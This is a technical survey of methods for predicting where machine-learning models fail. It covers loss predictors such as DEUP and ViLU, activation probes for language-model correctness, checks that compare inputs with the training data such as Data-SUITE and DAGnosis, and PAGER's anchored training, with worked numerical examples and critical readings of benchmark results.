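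DEUP, which Lahlou and colleagues proposed in 2021, works with any loss. It can therefore judge a regression model that returns a single number and no probabilities. Take a predictor of how many days patients will stay in hospital. The first step is to run it on held-out patients whose stays are known, and record the loss for each one. The second is to train an error predictor, e(x), to estimate that loss from the patient's features. The last is to subtract an estimate of the noise in the outcome, a(x):

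u(x) = e(x) − a(x)

If both estimates are right, u(x) is the excess risk, the part of the risk that comes from the predictor's ignorance.

Suppose four held-out patients in group A all have a predicted stay of 6 days and actually stay 7, 8, 10 and 11 days. The squared errors are 1, 4, 16 and 25, so e(x) should be about 11.5 for similar patients. Subtracting a noise variance of 2.5 leaves a u(x) of 9, which is consistent with the prediction being 3 days below the true average of 9 days, since 3 squared is 9. In group B, e(x) is 12, but stays vary so much that the noise variance is 11 and u(x) is only 1. Collecting more data would probably help much more for group A than for group B.

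When no noise estimate is available, Lahlou and colleagues set a(x) to zero. In the example, u(x) then becomes 11.5 for group A and 12 for group B, so someone choosing which patients to study next would wrongly pick group B. If a(x) were instead overestimated at 12 for group A, u(x) would be −0.5, which is impossible for an excess risk, and the group would look perfectly understood. An error in a(x) that is the same for every patient does not change the ranking.

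The noise estimate matters little for deciding which predictions to accept, since e(x) estimates the total risk on its own.

Good noise estimates are hard to get. A laboratory can measure noise by repeating an experiment on the same input, but a hospital cannot repeat a patient's admission. Lahlou and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using optimisation tests without noise and setting a(x) to zero in their tests on images and drug combinations. Their results are therefore mainly evidence about e(x).

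The image test showed house numbers to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual loss was 0.43 for DEUP, 0.38 for an ensemble and 0.29 for dropout. DEUP was no better than the ensemble at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of 0.93 for both. DEUP's error predictor also used another method's uncertainty estimate as an input, so that method accounts for some of DEUP's performance. In the drug test, the ensemble consistently underestimated its errors, while DEUP got their order of magnitude right. DEUP's results were weak in the 2026 tests by Wizgall and colleagues, so it may not have the same advantage everywhere.

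### Why errors on the training data mislead

The recorded losses have to come from cases the predictor was not trained on. A large network can fit its training data almost perfectly, so its training losses are close to zero even in regions where it will do badly on new cases. An error predictor trained on those losses would learn that the network is nearly always right.

If there is no spare labelled data, DEUP can split the training data into, for example, five parts, train a new copy of the predictor on four of them and record its losses on the fifth. In the image test, Lahlou and colleagues left out whole classes at a time so that the losses included mistakes on unfamiliar objects. But these copies are trained on less data, so the predictor in use may make different mistakes.

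Retraining the main predictor also makes its previously recorded errors unreliable. Once a badly predicted case joins the training data, the error on similar cases usually shrinks, but the record still shows a large loss. Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the error predictor extra inputs that describe the current state of training, such as how densely the training data cover the area around x and how much the members of an ensemble disagree there. They found that x alone was not enough to predict the error when the main predictor kept changing.

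### Predicting the size of the loss, or right and wrong

For a classifier, the second model can predict either the loss or whether the answer is wrong. These two targets can rank cases differently. A common training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Suppose a classifier gives the true class 0.45 on one scan and no other class more than 0.40. The answer is right and the loss is 0.80. On another scan it gives the true class 0.48 and a wrong class 0.52, so the answer is wrong but the loss is 0.73. A second model that predicted both losses perfectly would rank the wrong answer as safer than the right one.

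*ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, ICCV 2025) directly predicts whether CLIP has classified an image correctly. CLIP is a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written labels such as "a photo of a husky". It turns the image and each label into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and chooses the label whose embedding is most similar to the image's.

ViLU's second model receives the image embedding, the embedding of the chosen label, and a weighted average of the embeddings of all the candidate labels. The weights depend on the image, so the average can show that "Eskimo dog" was a plausible alternative to "Siberian husky". A small neural network turns these inputs into an estimated probability of failure, ŷ. Its training loss, averaged over the cases in a batch, is

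−[w y ln ŷ + (1 − y) ln(1 − ŷ)]

where y is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The weight w is ln(1 + number correct / number wrong). In a batch with 950 correct answers and 50 mistakes, w is ln 20, or about 3, so each mistake counts three times as much as a correct answer.

Predicting correctness instead of the loss raised AUROC from 0.848 to 0.886 on ImageNet and from 0.951 to 0.977 on CIFAR-10, before any weighting. Weighting added about 0.01 more on ImageNet and slightly less on CIFAR-10. The next table compares the full method's AUROC with that of CLIP's maximum softmax probability and that of a second model that sees only the image and predicts the loss.

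| Dataset | CLIP's accuracy | Softmax | Image-only second model | ViLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 0.899 | 0.966 | 0.983 |
| ImageNet | 62.0% | 0.808 | 0.787 | 0.895 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 35.8% | 0.641 | 0.959 | 0.988 |
| Aircraft models | 18.1% | 0.757 | 0.748 | 0.810 |
| Average of 13 datasets | 62.7% | 0.818 | 0.850 | 0.932 |

These gains are far larger than any the previous section found from rearranging a classifier's own outputs. But the comparison with softmax slightly favours ViLU, because ViLU learned from labelled images in each dataset and CLIP did not. CLIP mislabels about two-thirds of the satellite images, and a second model could predict those errors very well just by recognising the types of land that CLIP usually gets wrong. By Gollakota and colleagues' argument, the same labels could probably have made CLIP itself much more accurate.

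Most of the advantage disappeared when Lafon and colleagues trained ViLU on 12 million captioned web images and applied it to 12 other datasets without retraining. They measured the share of correct answers that a method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the mistakes. This share, where lower is better, averaged 68.6% for ViLU, 70.5% for softmax and 89.1% for the image-only second model. ViLU did worse than softmax on four of the datasets, including cars (84.1% against 73.4%), although the paper describes it as better on all 12.

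### Reading a language model's activations

While a language model processes text, it computes lists of internal numbers called activations. A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that takes activations as input. To predict correctness, researchers save the language model's activations as it answers questions with known answers, then train a probe to distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. This requires access to the activations, which many commercial services do not provide.

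Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on a model's activations after it had read a question but before it wrote anything. On maths problems, their probe for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B predicted whether a single answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that saw only the words of the question. On programming problems, the word-only classifier often did nearly as well as the probe, and for one model it did slightly better (0.83 against 0.81), so part of what a probe learns may be which kinds of question are hard.

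Failures became harder to predict as the model became more accurate. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from low to high increased its accuracy in maths from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. One possible reason for the drop is that, at high effort, the answer depends more on reasoning that happens after the probe makes its prediction. Replacing the probe's weighted sum with a small neural network brought the AUROC back to 0.76.

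The probes were still good enough to save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained one for each of five model settings and sent each question to the setting with the highest score, calculated as the predicted chance of success minus a penalty for cost. On a standard set of maths problems, this matched the most accurate setting's accuracy of 92% at about 70% lower cost.

They did not test whether a probe trained on maths works on code. Among studies that do test new kinds of question, results differ on how well probes transfer. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on trivia for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other factual datasets, better than the models' own stated confidence did. They were weaker on school maths problems, with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.7.

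*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found much less transfer. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Probes retrained on each dataset worked well, so the activations contained the information, but in a different direction from the one learned on TruthfulQA. Training on several datasets together helped all five instruction-tuned models tested. For Mistral-7B, it added 42 and 33 percentage points on two unseen datasets.

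*How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (Jafar, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) provides a more controlled comparison, using a single model, Gemma-3-4B. Across nine collections of medical questions, the average AUROC was 0.624 when the probe was trained and tested on the same collection, and 0.558 when it was tested on a different one. Across five reading-comprehension datasets, the average fell from 0.759 to 0.709 when the test dataset differed from the training dataset. Probes trained on medical questions and tested on reading comprehension did no better than guessing, and neither did probes trained and tested the other way round (the two averages were 0.500 and 0.489).

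Training the probe on eight medical collections pooled together raised its AUROC on an unseen ninth to 0.627. Using only 250 of the 2,560 activation values raised it further, to 0.689. But 250 values chosen at random reached 0.678, so the improvement came mostly from using fewer values, which reduced overfitting.

Probes may transfer badly because they learn shortcuts. If wrong answers in one dataset tend to be longer, length predicts failure there but perhaps not elsewhere. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, blocked this shortcut by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to judge whether that word was accurate. Each answer appears with both words, so its length alone can't indicate which word is accurate.

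The probes were trained on trivia questions and tested on two other datasets, using three small models. The new probes beat ordinary ones in five of the six tests. For Gemma-2-2B, AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.74 on one dataset and from 0.54 to 0.65 on the other. On the original trivia questions, ordinary probes did better for two of the three models, as we would expect if the shortcuts worked there. The two kinds of probe also read activations at different points in the text, which may explain some of the difference.

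How well probes transfer to new datasets also depends on the language model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes for a Llama model kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while probes for Gemma and Qwen models lost all of theirs.

Probes can also give confident labels when the language model has no relevant knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested probes on 16 open models. Common designs, which label statements as true or false, often gave a confident label to statements about invented towns and medicines. A new design with a third option, "neither", handled these statements better and transferred better to new subjects.

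It isn't clear that using activations is worth the extra effort. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that a language model was not noticeably better than other models at predicting its own correctness. A single model trained on the past answers of several language models did better than models trained separately for each. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) tested six diffusion models, which write code by repeatedly refining a whole draft, and found that probes did not consistently outperform the models' own confidence. Nearly all this evidence comes from open models much weaker than today's best. For now, it seems wise to assume that a probe works only on the kind of question it was trained on, and to check that it outperforms the model's own probabilities on those questions.

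### The shortage of mistakes

A predictor that is 95% accurate makes about 50 mistakes per 1,000 labelled cases. If 800 of those cases train the second model and 200 test it, the test includes about ten mistakes. A second model that catches seven of them appears to catch 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. More accurate predictors make mistakes even scarcer. At 99% accuracy, it takes 5,000 labelled cases to collect 50 mistakes.

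Gemma got only 8 of 130 test questions wrong in a collection of medical questions from iCliniq, a telemedicine service. On this test, a probe trained on iCliniq's own questions had an AUROC of 0.48, while one trained on the other eight collections had an AUROC of 0.83. Training on many mistakes from other collections seems to have helped more than training on a few from iCliniq, but both figures are very uncertain because the test included only eight mistakes.

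Giving each mistake more weight, as ViLU does, keeps the second model from ignoring mistakes but doesn't add kinds of mistake that are missing from the sample. Predicting the size of the loss might help more when mistakes are rare, because the second model can also learn from near misses, which are correct answers with a high loss. Lafon and colleagues' results don't settle this, because CLIP was wrong on 38% of ImageNet images, which gave their second model plenty of mistakes to learn from.

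### Describing the subgroups that fail

A description of where a predictor fails, such as "patients under forty from one make of scanner", shows a hospital what is going wrong, which a score for each case does not. Staff might then repair the scanner or collect more training images. One way to find such descriptions is to search combinations of features for subgroups in which the predictor does unusually badly.

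Du, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformalized Exceptional Model Mining*, base their search on conformal prediction sets. They calibrate the sets on labelled cases, then record the size of the set for every remaining case. In regression, they use the width of an interval instead. The search considers subgroups defined by up to two conditions and gives each subgroup S the score

φ(S) = average size over all cases − average size in S

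A strongly negative score means the predictor is unusually uncertain in that subgroup. On Californian house prices, the worst subgroup was districts with high incomes and a median house age above 46 years. The intervals there averaged about $397,000 wide, compared with $279,000 overall.

This search finds subgroups where the predictor is uncertain but ignores whether its predictions were right, so a subgroup in which it is confidently wrong would have small sets and look safe. Searching for high error rates would solve that problem, but it needs an outcome label for every case in the search.

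Either search can turn up patterns that are due to chance. Suppose a predictor makes mistakes at random on 5% of cases. A subgroup of 50 cases has about a 1.2% chance of containing seven or more mistakes, an error rate of at least 14%. Someone who searches 800 subgroups of this size should expect to find about nine with error rates that high, and it would be easy to invent an explanation for each.

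Du and colleagues guard against this by setting a minimum subgroup size, but some of their findings still look fragile. In their wine-quality data, the most uncertain subgroup had an average set size of exactly 5, compared with 2.47 overall. A whole-number average suggests the subgroup may contain very few wines. Their three most uncertain subgroups of news articles share one condition and have identical scores, so they probably contain almost the same articles, described in three ways.

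A safer check is to label new cases from the subgroup after the search. Fifty new cases should contain about seven mistakes if the error rate really is 14%, but only two or three if the pattern was due to chance.

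## Comparing inputs with the training data

A second model needs a record of the predictor's mistakes, which can take years to build up. A hospital that predicts ten-year survival must wait ten years for its first full set of outcome labels, but it has the patients' ages and blood tests immediately. Another approach avoids this wait by flagging inputs that fit poorly with the training data. In its purest form, it uses neither outcome labels nor the predictor.

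### Reconstructing a patient record

In *Data-SUITE*, Seedat, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) developed this approach for tables, such as patient records with one row per patient and one column per feature. They wanted to find records that lie within the general range of the training data but fit it badly.

Data-SUITE first adds synthetic records to the training data, as many as there are real ones. It draws them from a vine copula, a statistical model that learns each feature's distribution separately and then links the features in pairs. Principal component analysis then compresses each record to half as many numbers, keeping the combinations of features that vary most. For each feature, a decision tree tries to reconstruct the original value from the compressed record. Conformal calibration turns the reconstruction into an interval:

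g_i(z) ± ε_i σ_i(x)

Here z is the compressed record, g_i(z) is the reconstructed value of feature i, and σ_i(x) is another small model's estimate of how hard that feature is to reconstruct for this patient. The multiplier ε_i comes from held-out records and is just large enough for the intervals to contain about 95% of those records' values. If the tree reconstructs a value of 20, σ is 9 and ε is 2, the interval runs from 2 to 38. Calibration compares each reconstruction with the recorded value, so it needs held-out records but no outcome labels.

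Suppose a man has prostate cancer. PSA is a blood protein whose level prostate tumours tend to raise, the Gleason grade rates how abnormal the tumour looks under a microscope, and the stage measures how far the cancer has spread.

| Feature | Recorded value | Interval | Width as a share of the feature's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 67 | 58 to 76 | 0.31 |
| PSA | 90 | 2 to 38 | 0.37 |
| Gleason grade | 5 | 2.4 to 4.0 | 0.40 |
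| Stage | 1 | 1.8 to 3.6 | 0.60 |

Three of the four values lie outside their intervals. Data-SUITE labels a record inconsistent when more than half of its features do, so this record is inconsistent. It measures uncertainty separately, as the average relative width of the intervals, which is 0.42 here. If another patient's values were all inside their intervals but the average width was 0.70, his record would be consistent but more uncertain, because the compressed record gives little indication of what his features should be. An age mistyped as 6 might not make a record inconsistent, since it could put only one of the four features outside its interval.

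Each feature's interval is guaranteed to contain the recorded value in at least 95% of new records. This guarantee requires exchangeability, which means shuffling the new records together with the calibration records would not change their joint distribution. Some of the calibration records are synthetic, so the guarantee also depends on how well the copula reproduces the distribution of real patient records. The guarantee applies to each feature separately. If misses were independent, 19% of ordinary patients with four features would have at least one value outside its interval, but only about 1 in 2,000 would have three or more.

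None of this measures prediction errors, so the intervals could contain 95% of the values of every feature even if the predictor was wrong for half of the patients. Only experiments can show whether a predictor does worse on the flagged records.

### Do predictors do worse on flagged records?

Seedat and colleagues first simulated records with three correlated features. They trained a linear regression to predict the third feature from the other two, then added random noise to half of the test records. The mean squared error was 0.89 on the whole test set, 0.20 on the 100 records with the narrowest intervals and 2.32 on the inconsistent records. But this was an easy test, because the noise caused both the odd features and the errors.

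The researchers then used three real datasets. One model learned to predict prostate cancer deaths from data on American patients and was then applied to British patients. Another predicted whether people in census data earned more than $50,000, and a third whether an Australian electricity price would rise. The researchers compared accuracy on the most certain 5% of cases with accuracy on the most uncertain 5%, did the same for 10%, 15% and so on up to 100%, and averaged the differences. Data-SUITE's average gap was 0.11 on the cancer data, 0.64 on incomes and 0.26 on electricity. The best competing method reached 0.08, 0.56 and 0.15.

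The income result is suspiciously close to the largest possible value of this average, about 0.67, which requires a predictor that is right on the entire certain half and wrong on the entire uncertain half. A predictor that is wrong nearly every time on a yes-or-no question has probably learned a false rule about some group. *DAGnosis* (Huynh, Berrevoets and colleagues, 2024) deliberately created this situation with the same census data by using a training set in which all the women had high incomes and adding women with low incomes to the test set. Data-SUITE's split may have had a similar effect, since its most uncertain cases were typically women. The cancer result is probably a better guide to what a hospital could expect.

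Data-SUITE came first in the income ranking whether the predictor was a random forest, a neural network, boosted decision trees or a model designed to resist outliers.

Data-SUITE's compression turned out to be a weakness, because each compressed number mixes several features and one bad value can spoil the reconstruction of the others. Huynh and colleagues, a team that included all three of Data-SUITE's developers, replaced it with DAGnosis. DAGnosis learns a graph of which features depend directly on which, then reconstructs each feature from only the smallest set of other features that makes the rest redundant. The team simulated records with four features and corrupted only the last. In the records it flagged, Data-SUITE put an average of 3.48 features outside their intervals, while DAGnosis averaged 1.05.

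With 100 features, DAGnosis found 72% of the corrupted records and Data-SUITE found 40%. The researchers generated these records from the kind of graph DAGnosis looks for, which probably improved its result. The finding about compression is still convincing, because real tables often contain many features that are largely unrelated.

### Distances between learned features

Reconstructing one feature at a time makes less sense for images, where a single pixel means little. Researchers usually measure distances between a trained classifier's learned features instead. This makes the method somewhat less independent of the predictor, since each classifier has its own features.

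The Mahalanobis distance allows for how much the features normally vary. If h is the list of features for a new image, μ_c is the average for class c and Σ describes how the features vary together within a class, the score is

d(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 5. An image 5 units from the nearest class average along the first feature scores 25, while one 5 units away along the second scores 1. Nearest-neighbour scores, such as the one used in CANARY, instead measure the distance to individual training images.

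Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026, first posted in 2025) compared such scores with probability-based ones in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They trained a convolutional network from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer on image collections with 10 to 200 classes. They tested both networks on images of other classes, sorted into near, middle and far by their similarity to the training images.

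For mistakes on ordinary test images, probability-based scores were best with both networks. With the convolutional network, scores computed from the logits and NNGuide, which uses nearest neighbours, did well on near images, while geometric scores did best on middle and far images. The geometric scores included NNGuide and CTM, which compares an image's features with those typical of each class, as well as a score for distance to the classifier's decision boundary. With the vision transformer, different methods did best at all three distances. They included GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients, and a method that compresses and reconstructs the features, much as Data-SUITE does for tables, and treats a large reconstruction error as a warning.

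Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference to the shape of the feature space. Training can pull the images of each class into a tight cluster, with the clusters spread evenly apart, and images of a new class then tend to land in the gaps. Their convolutional networks came closer to this arrangement than the fine-tuned transformer, which kept more of the structure from its earlier training. It is therefore risky to assume that a distance score that works on one network will work on another. The best type of score may also depend on the subject of the images. They cite OpenMIBOOD, a 2025 benchmark of medical images in which feature-based scores mostly beat probability-based ones.

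In the tests on other classes, the researchers compared the new images only with familiar images that the classifier had got right. The classifier gets every image from a new class wrong, so detecting new images and detecting mistakes were the same task in these tests. The results therefore don't show that distance predicts mistakes in general.

Distance scores can also miss inputs from new classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish planes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, because the network had never needed features that tell dogs from cats. In tests with larger networks, keeping only the most useful features raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But choosing them required examples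 of the unfamiliar images, and the best features for one kind of image made detection worse for others.

### Unusual but easy, ordinary but hard

The main objection to all these methods is that a predictor can handle an unusual input well and get an ordinary one wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of this by simulating a perfect detector of unusual images, which rejected every image from a new class and accepted every ordinary one. In most tests with new classes, the detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors were on ordinary images. With blurred or brightened images and deliberate attacks, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct answers.

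Whether an unusual input is hard can depend on the predictor. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives an example with a repeating pattern, in which the training data and the rule of repetition together determined the answers to 56% of one set of test queries. A nearest-neighbour check still rejected these queries, which were on average farther from the training data than the others. An ensemble that had not learned the rule failed on both groups. The rejections were therefore correct for the ensemble but wrong for a model that had learned the rule, and a check that ignores the predictor cannot distinguish the two cases.

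*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent test on real data. It covers TabPFN and TabICL, two models that read a table of labelled examples and predict new rows without further training. In seven of the 14 datasets the shift was harmless, meaning that accuracy fell by less than 5 percentage points or rose. In the other seven, accuracy fell by 7 to 84 points. Each method was applied to batches of 128 cases, with its threshold set to give false alarms on 5% of unshifted batches. The table shows each method's average results for each group of seven datasets.

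| Score | Batches flagged, harmless shifts | Batches flagged, harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 55% | 95% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 87% | 64% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 86% | 86% |

Mahalanobis distance raised more alarms for harmless shifts than for harmful ones. On the census income data, all three scores flagged every batch even though accuracy rose by 9.4 points.

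The reason is fairly simple. Let M be the set of inputs on which the predictor is wrong. If the correct answer for each input stays the same, then

change in error rate = P_new(M) − P_old(M)

where P_old(M) and P_new(M) are the shares of cases in M before and after the shift. Suppose a hospital opens a clinic for older patients, whom its predictor handles as well as everyone else. The inputs change a great deal, but the share in M doesn't, so accuracy stays the same. A distance score reacts to the movement anyway.

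The opposite problem arises when the inputs stay the same but their relation to the outcome changes. If a new drug halves deaths among patients with the same records, the old mortality predictor becomes badly wrong, but checking those records cannot reveal the error. Nguyen and colleagues exclude such changes from the scope of their monitor, which also works without outcome labels for the new cases.

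This is a serious gap for methods designed for tables. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) notes that such changes are common in tabular data because tables often omit variables that affect the outcome. In images, changes in the inputs themselves are more common, since people usually agree on what a picture shows.

### What an input check is good for

An input's distance from the training data gives some information about the model's error. In *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026), a model estimated the number of fungal species in soil. The tenth of samples least like the training data accounted for about 1.65 times its proportional share of the total error, compared with nearly 4 times for the tenth with the largest errors. The tenth with the highest predicted number of species accounted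 for 1.94 times its share, so the model's prediction was a better indicator of error than distance was.

Environmental researchers also use distance from the training data to decide where an accuracy estimate applies. The "area of applicability" of a map excludes places whose inputs differ from the training data more than the held-out inputs did during cross-validation. In an example from *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026), the cross-validated accuracy matched the map's true accuracy better after this exclusion. Distance is better suited to this more modest use than to finding individual errors.

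The strongest reply to the objection is that one input check can serve many predictors. A hospital that uses the same records to predict survival, length of stay and readmission needs only one check, and can run it before any of the predictors exist. The check can also show the hospital which kinds of patient to add to its training data. Seedat and colleagues found similar PSA levels in the American and British patients overall, but the British patients rated most uncertain differed from the Americans most similar to them in PSA, treatment and other illnesses.

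DAGnosis can be more specific, flagging individual features of an input. For a Peruvian woman who worked as a machine operator, it flagged her country of birth. Its graph linked country to occupation, and every woman with that job in the training data came from the United States. The classifier had misclassified her income, and Data-SUITE had not flagged her.

Using the same check to predict failures still requires a few outcome labels for each predictor. If a survival model is wrong on 20% of flagged records and 5% of the others, the flag is useful for that model. If the error rates for length of stay are 12% and 11%, the flag is little help to the hospital in deciding which of those predictions to review.

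## Training the predictor to reveal its own failures

Checking inputs alone doesn't show how well a particular predictor handles unusual cases, and collecting a record of past mistakes takes time. PAGER, a method for regression networks (Thiagarajan et al., 2024), is designed to avoid both problems by changing how the predictor is trained. It uses the outcome labels in the training data twice, first to train the network and then to test how well the network can relate each new input to training examples. In its basic form, it needs no second model or calibration set.

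### A reference and a difference

PAGER depends on anchoring, a training method that Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues introduced in *Single Model Uncertainty Estimation via Stochastic Data Centering* (2022). An anchored network receives each input x as a reference r, drawn from the training data, and the difference x − r. These add up to x, so the network loses no information about it. Only the first layer has to change, because it takes in twice as many numbers.

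Suppose a network predicts length of stay in hospital from age alone, and receives each age as a reference age and the difference from it. A training patient aged 35 might enter as (30, +5) at one step and as (70, −35) at another, but the correct answer both times is that patient's own length of stay. Each step uses a new random reference, so over a long training run the network learns to give nearly the same answer whichever reference it receives.

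For a new patient, we run the network K times with different references. The mean of the answers is the prediction, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty:

μ = (1/K) Σ F(r_k, x − r_k)

σ = √[ Σ (F(r_k, x − r_k) − μ)² / (K − 1) ]

Between 10 and 20 references are usually enough. This imitates an ensemble with a single trained network.

### Why the answers spread

One unit in the network's first layer is enough to show where the disagreement starts. If the unit gives weight a to the reference and weight b to the difference, it computes

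a r + b(x − r) = b x + (a − b) r

*Quantifying uncertainty in machine learning on nuclear binding energy* (Huang, Wendt and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to explain the method. If a and b are equal, the reference cancels out. Otherwise the unit's value depends on the reference, and later layers have to undo the effect. They learn to do this on the training data, where inconsistent answers add to the loss, but they aren't trained to do it elsewhere, so the answers there can diverge.

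In a linear network, the term (a − b) r would vary by the same amount at every x, so its variation couldn't help identify unfamiliar inputs. Anchoring therefore relies on the nonlinear layers responding differently to those inputs, which seems plausible but isn't guaranteed.

The idea came from an experiment with ensembles. In 2022, Thiagarajan and colleagues trained several networks from identical starting weights, but subtracted a different constant from all the inputs each time. This leaves the distances between inputs unchanged, so we might expect every network to learn the same function. In the theory of very wide networks, however, a training example's influence on a prediction depends on the dot product of the two inputs, and

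(x_i − c)·(x_j − c) = x_i·x_j − c·(x_i + x_j − c)

The product of the one-number inputs 2 and 3 is 6, but it falls to 2 if we subtract 1 from both. The networks therefore learn slightly different functions. In a test with 20 training points, 20 networks of this kind disagreed most where there were no points, and a single anchored network with 20 references showed much the same pattern. Its answers vary less, though, because its training pushes them to agree.

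### Swapping the roles

Answers that agree can still be wrong, as with the ensemble that missed the same swings in every member. PAGER's second measurement compares the network with something already on record. It makes the new patient the reference and asks the network to predict the stay of a training patient:

Score 1(x) = max over r of |y_r − F(x, r − x)|

Here y_r is the training patient's known stay. The score is the largest error over a random batch of perhaps 100 training patients. Computing it does not require the new patient's outcome.

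For example, a network might be trained on patients aged 20 to 40 and 60 to 80, then used on a new patient aged 50, who falls in the gap. The figures below are invented.

| Training patient | Known stay (days) | Predicted stay of the new patient | Predicted stay of the training patient, with the new patient as reference | Error in the last prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
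| Aged 40 | 5 | 7 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Aged 70 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 3 |

In the first row, the network predicts the new patient's stay from the input (30, +20) and the training patient's stay from (50, −20). The three predictions for the new patient average 7 days, with a standard deviation of 1 day. Score 1 is 3 days, the largest error in the last column. For a 35-year-old patient, the standard deviation might be 0.1 days and Score 1 only 0.4 days, so PAGER would rank the 50-year-old as riskier on both measures.

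The main reason to add Score 1 is that it can signal possible error even when the predictions agree. If all three predictions for the new patient had been 7 days, the spread would have been zero, but Score 1 would still have been 3 days. Score 1 is still indirect evidence, because the known stays belong to other people. If patients in their fifties often have a complication that neither of the other age groups has, the network could recover every training patient's stay correctly and still be wrong about this one. Because Score 1 uses the largest error, it is also sensitive to unusual training cases. One patient who stayed 40 days for reasons unrelated to age could determine the score of nearly every new patient compared with him.

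When inputs are very far from the training data, the network may predict the training outcomes equally badly from all of them, so Score 1 can't separate moderate risk from high. Score 2 instead measures how much the new input must change before the network, using the altered version as its reference, predicts the training outcomes well. The method alters the input gradually until it reaches that point. If the 50-year-old patient's age had to change to 58, the score would be 8. An autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its inputs, penalises alterations that make the input unrealistic.

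### Four levels of risk

PAGER splits a batch of test cases into the lowest quarter, the middle half and the highest quarter, once by uncertainty and once by Score 1 or Score 2. It then combines the two results to determine the level of risk.

| Uncertainty | Score low or middle | Score high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | In-distribution | Low risk |
| Middle | Low risk | Moderate risk |
| High | Moderate risk | High risk |

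Combining uncertainty with Score 1 works better than using either alone. In a test on predicting the rotation angle of CIFAR-10 images, 13.45% of the cases that uncertainty alone placed in the two lower levels were among the 20% with the largest errors. The figure was 13.24% for Score 1 alone and 10.38% for the two together.

One of the artificial examples shows how uncertainty alone can miss failures. The true function is x², except between about 2.25 and 3, where it suddenly drops by 20. For unseen inputs between 2.2 and 2.7, the anchored network's answers agreed closely with each other but were wrong. PAGER marked this region as moderate risk. Over the whole function, however, its rate of missed failures was only slightly lower than with uncertainty alone (5.61% against 5.95%).

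### The comparison with DEUP and Data-SUITE

Thiagarajan and colleagues compared PAGER with DEUP, which trains a second model to predict the loss, and Data-SUITE, which checks the consistency of the features. Their main tests used nine tabular datasets with 2 to 32,000 features. The datasets included two mathematical test functions, simulated robot arms, Boston house prices, control of an F-16's ailerons, and interactions between drugs and their targets.

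During training, the researchers withheld part of each dataset's range of outcomes. In the "gaps" version, the network saw only the lowest 30% and the highest 40% of outcomes. In the "tails" version, it saw only the lowest 70%. They then tested the network on the whole range, which gave 18 tests in all.

This design produces failures reliably, since a network trained only on houses below a certain value will probably undervalue more expensive ones. The tests therefore mostly measure how well a method recognises cases from the withheld range. Errors within the training range, such as those due to noisy outcomes, probably matter less in these tests than they would in a hospital.

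The false-negative rate is the share of cases in the two lower risk levels whose true risk is in the top fifth of the test set. The false-positive rate is the share of cases in the two higher levels whose true risk is in the bottom fifth. Lower rates are better, and random grouping would give about 20% on both. The table shows some of the results, in percent, using Score 1 for PAGER.

| Test | DEUP, false negatives | Data-SUITE, false negatives | PAGER, false negatives | DEUP, false positives | Data-SUITE, false positives | PAGER, false positives |
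|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy function, gaps | 9.25 | 19.69 | 10.86 | 10.04 | 15.32 | 5.04 |
| Robot arm (Kinematics), gaps | 17.58 | 18.40 | 6.42 | 18.67 | 10.67 | 12.04 |
| Ailerons, gaps | 14.39 | 11.23 | 0.91 | 15.96 | 8.03 | 4.05 |
| House prices, tails | 2.11 | 17.89 | 1.05 | 8.77 | 19.30 | 3.51 |
| Drug–target interactions, tails | 19.23 | 20.06 | 6.67 | 17.34 | 14.07 | 9.09 |
| Average of all 18 tests | 12.4 | 15.5 | 5.6 | 12.5 | 14.4 | 5.7 |

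On average, PAGER reduces both false negatives and false positives by more than 50%, as the paper reports, but not on every dataset. Score 1 cuts average false negatives by 55% compared with DEUP and by 64% compared with Data-SUITE. Compared with whichever of these two methods did better on each test, Score 1 more than halved false negatives in nine of 18 tests and false positives in nine, but more than halved both in only five.

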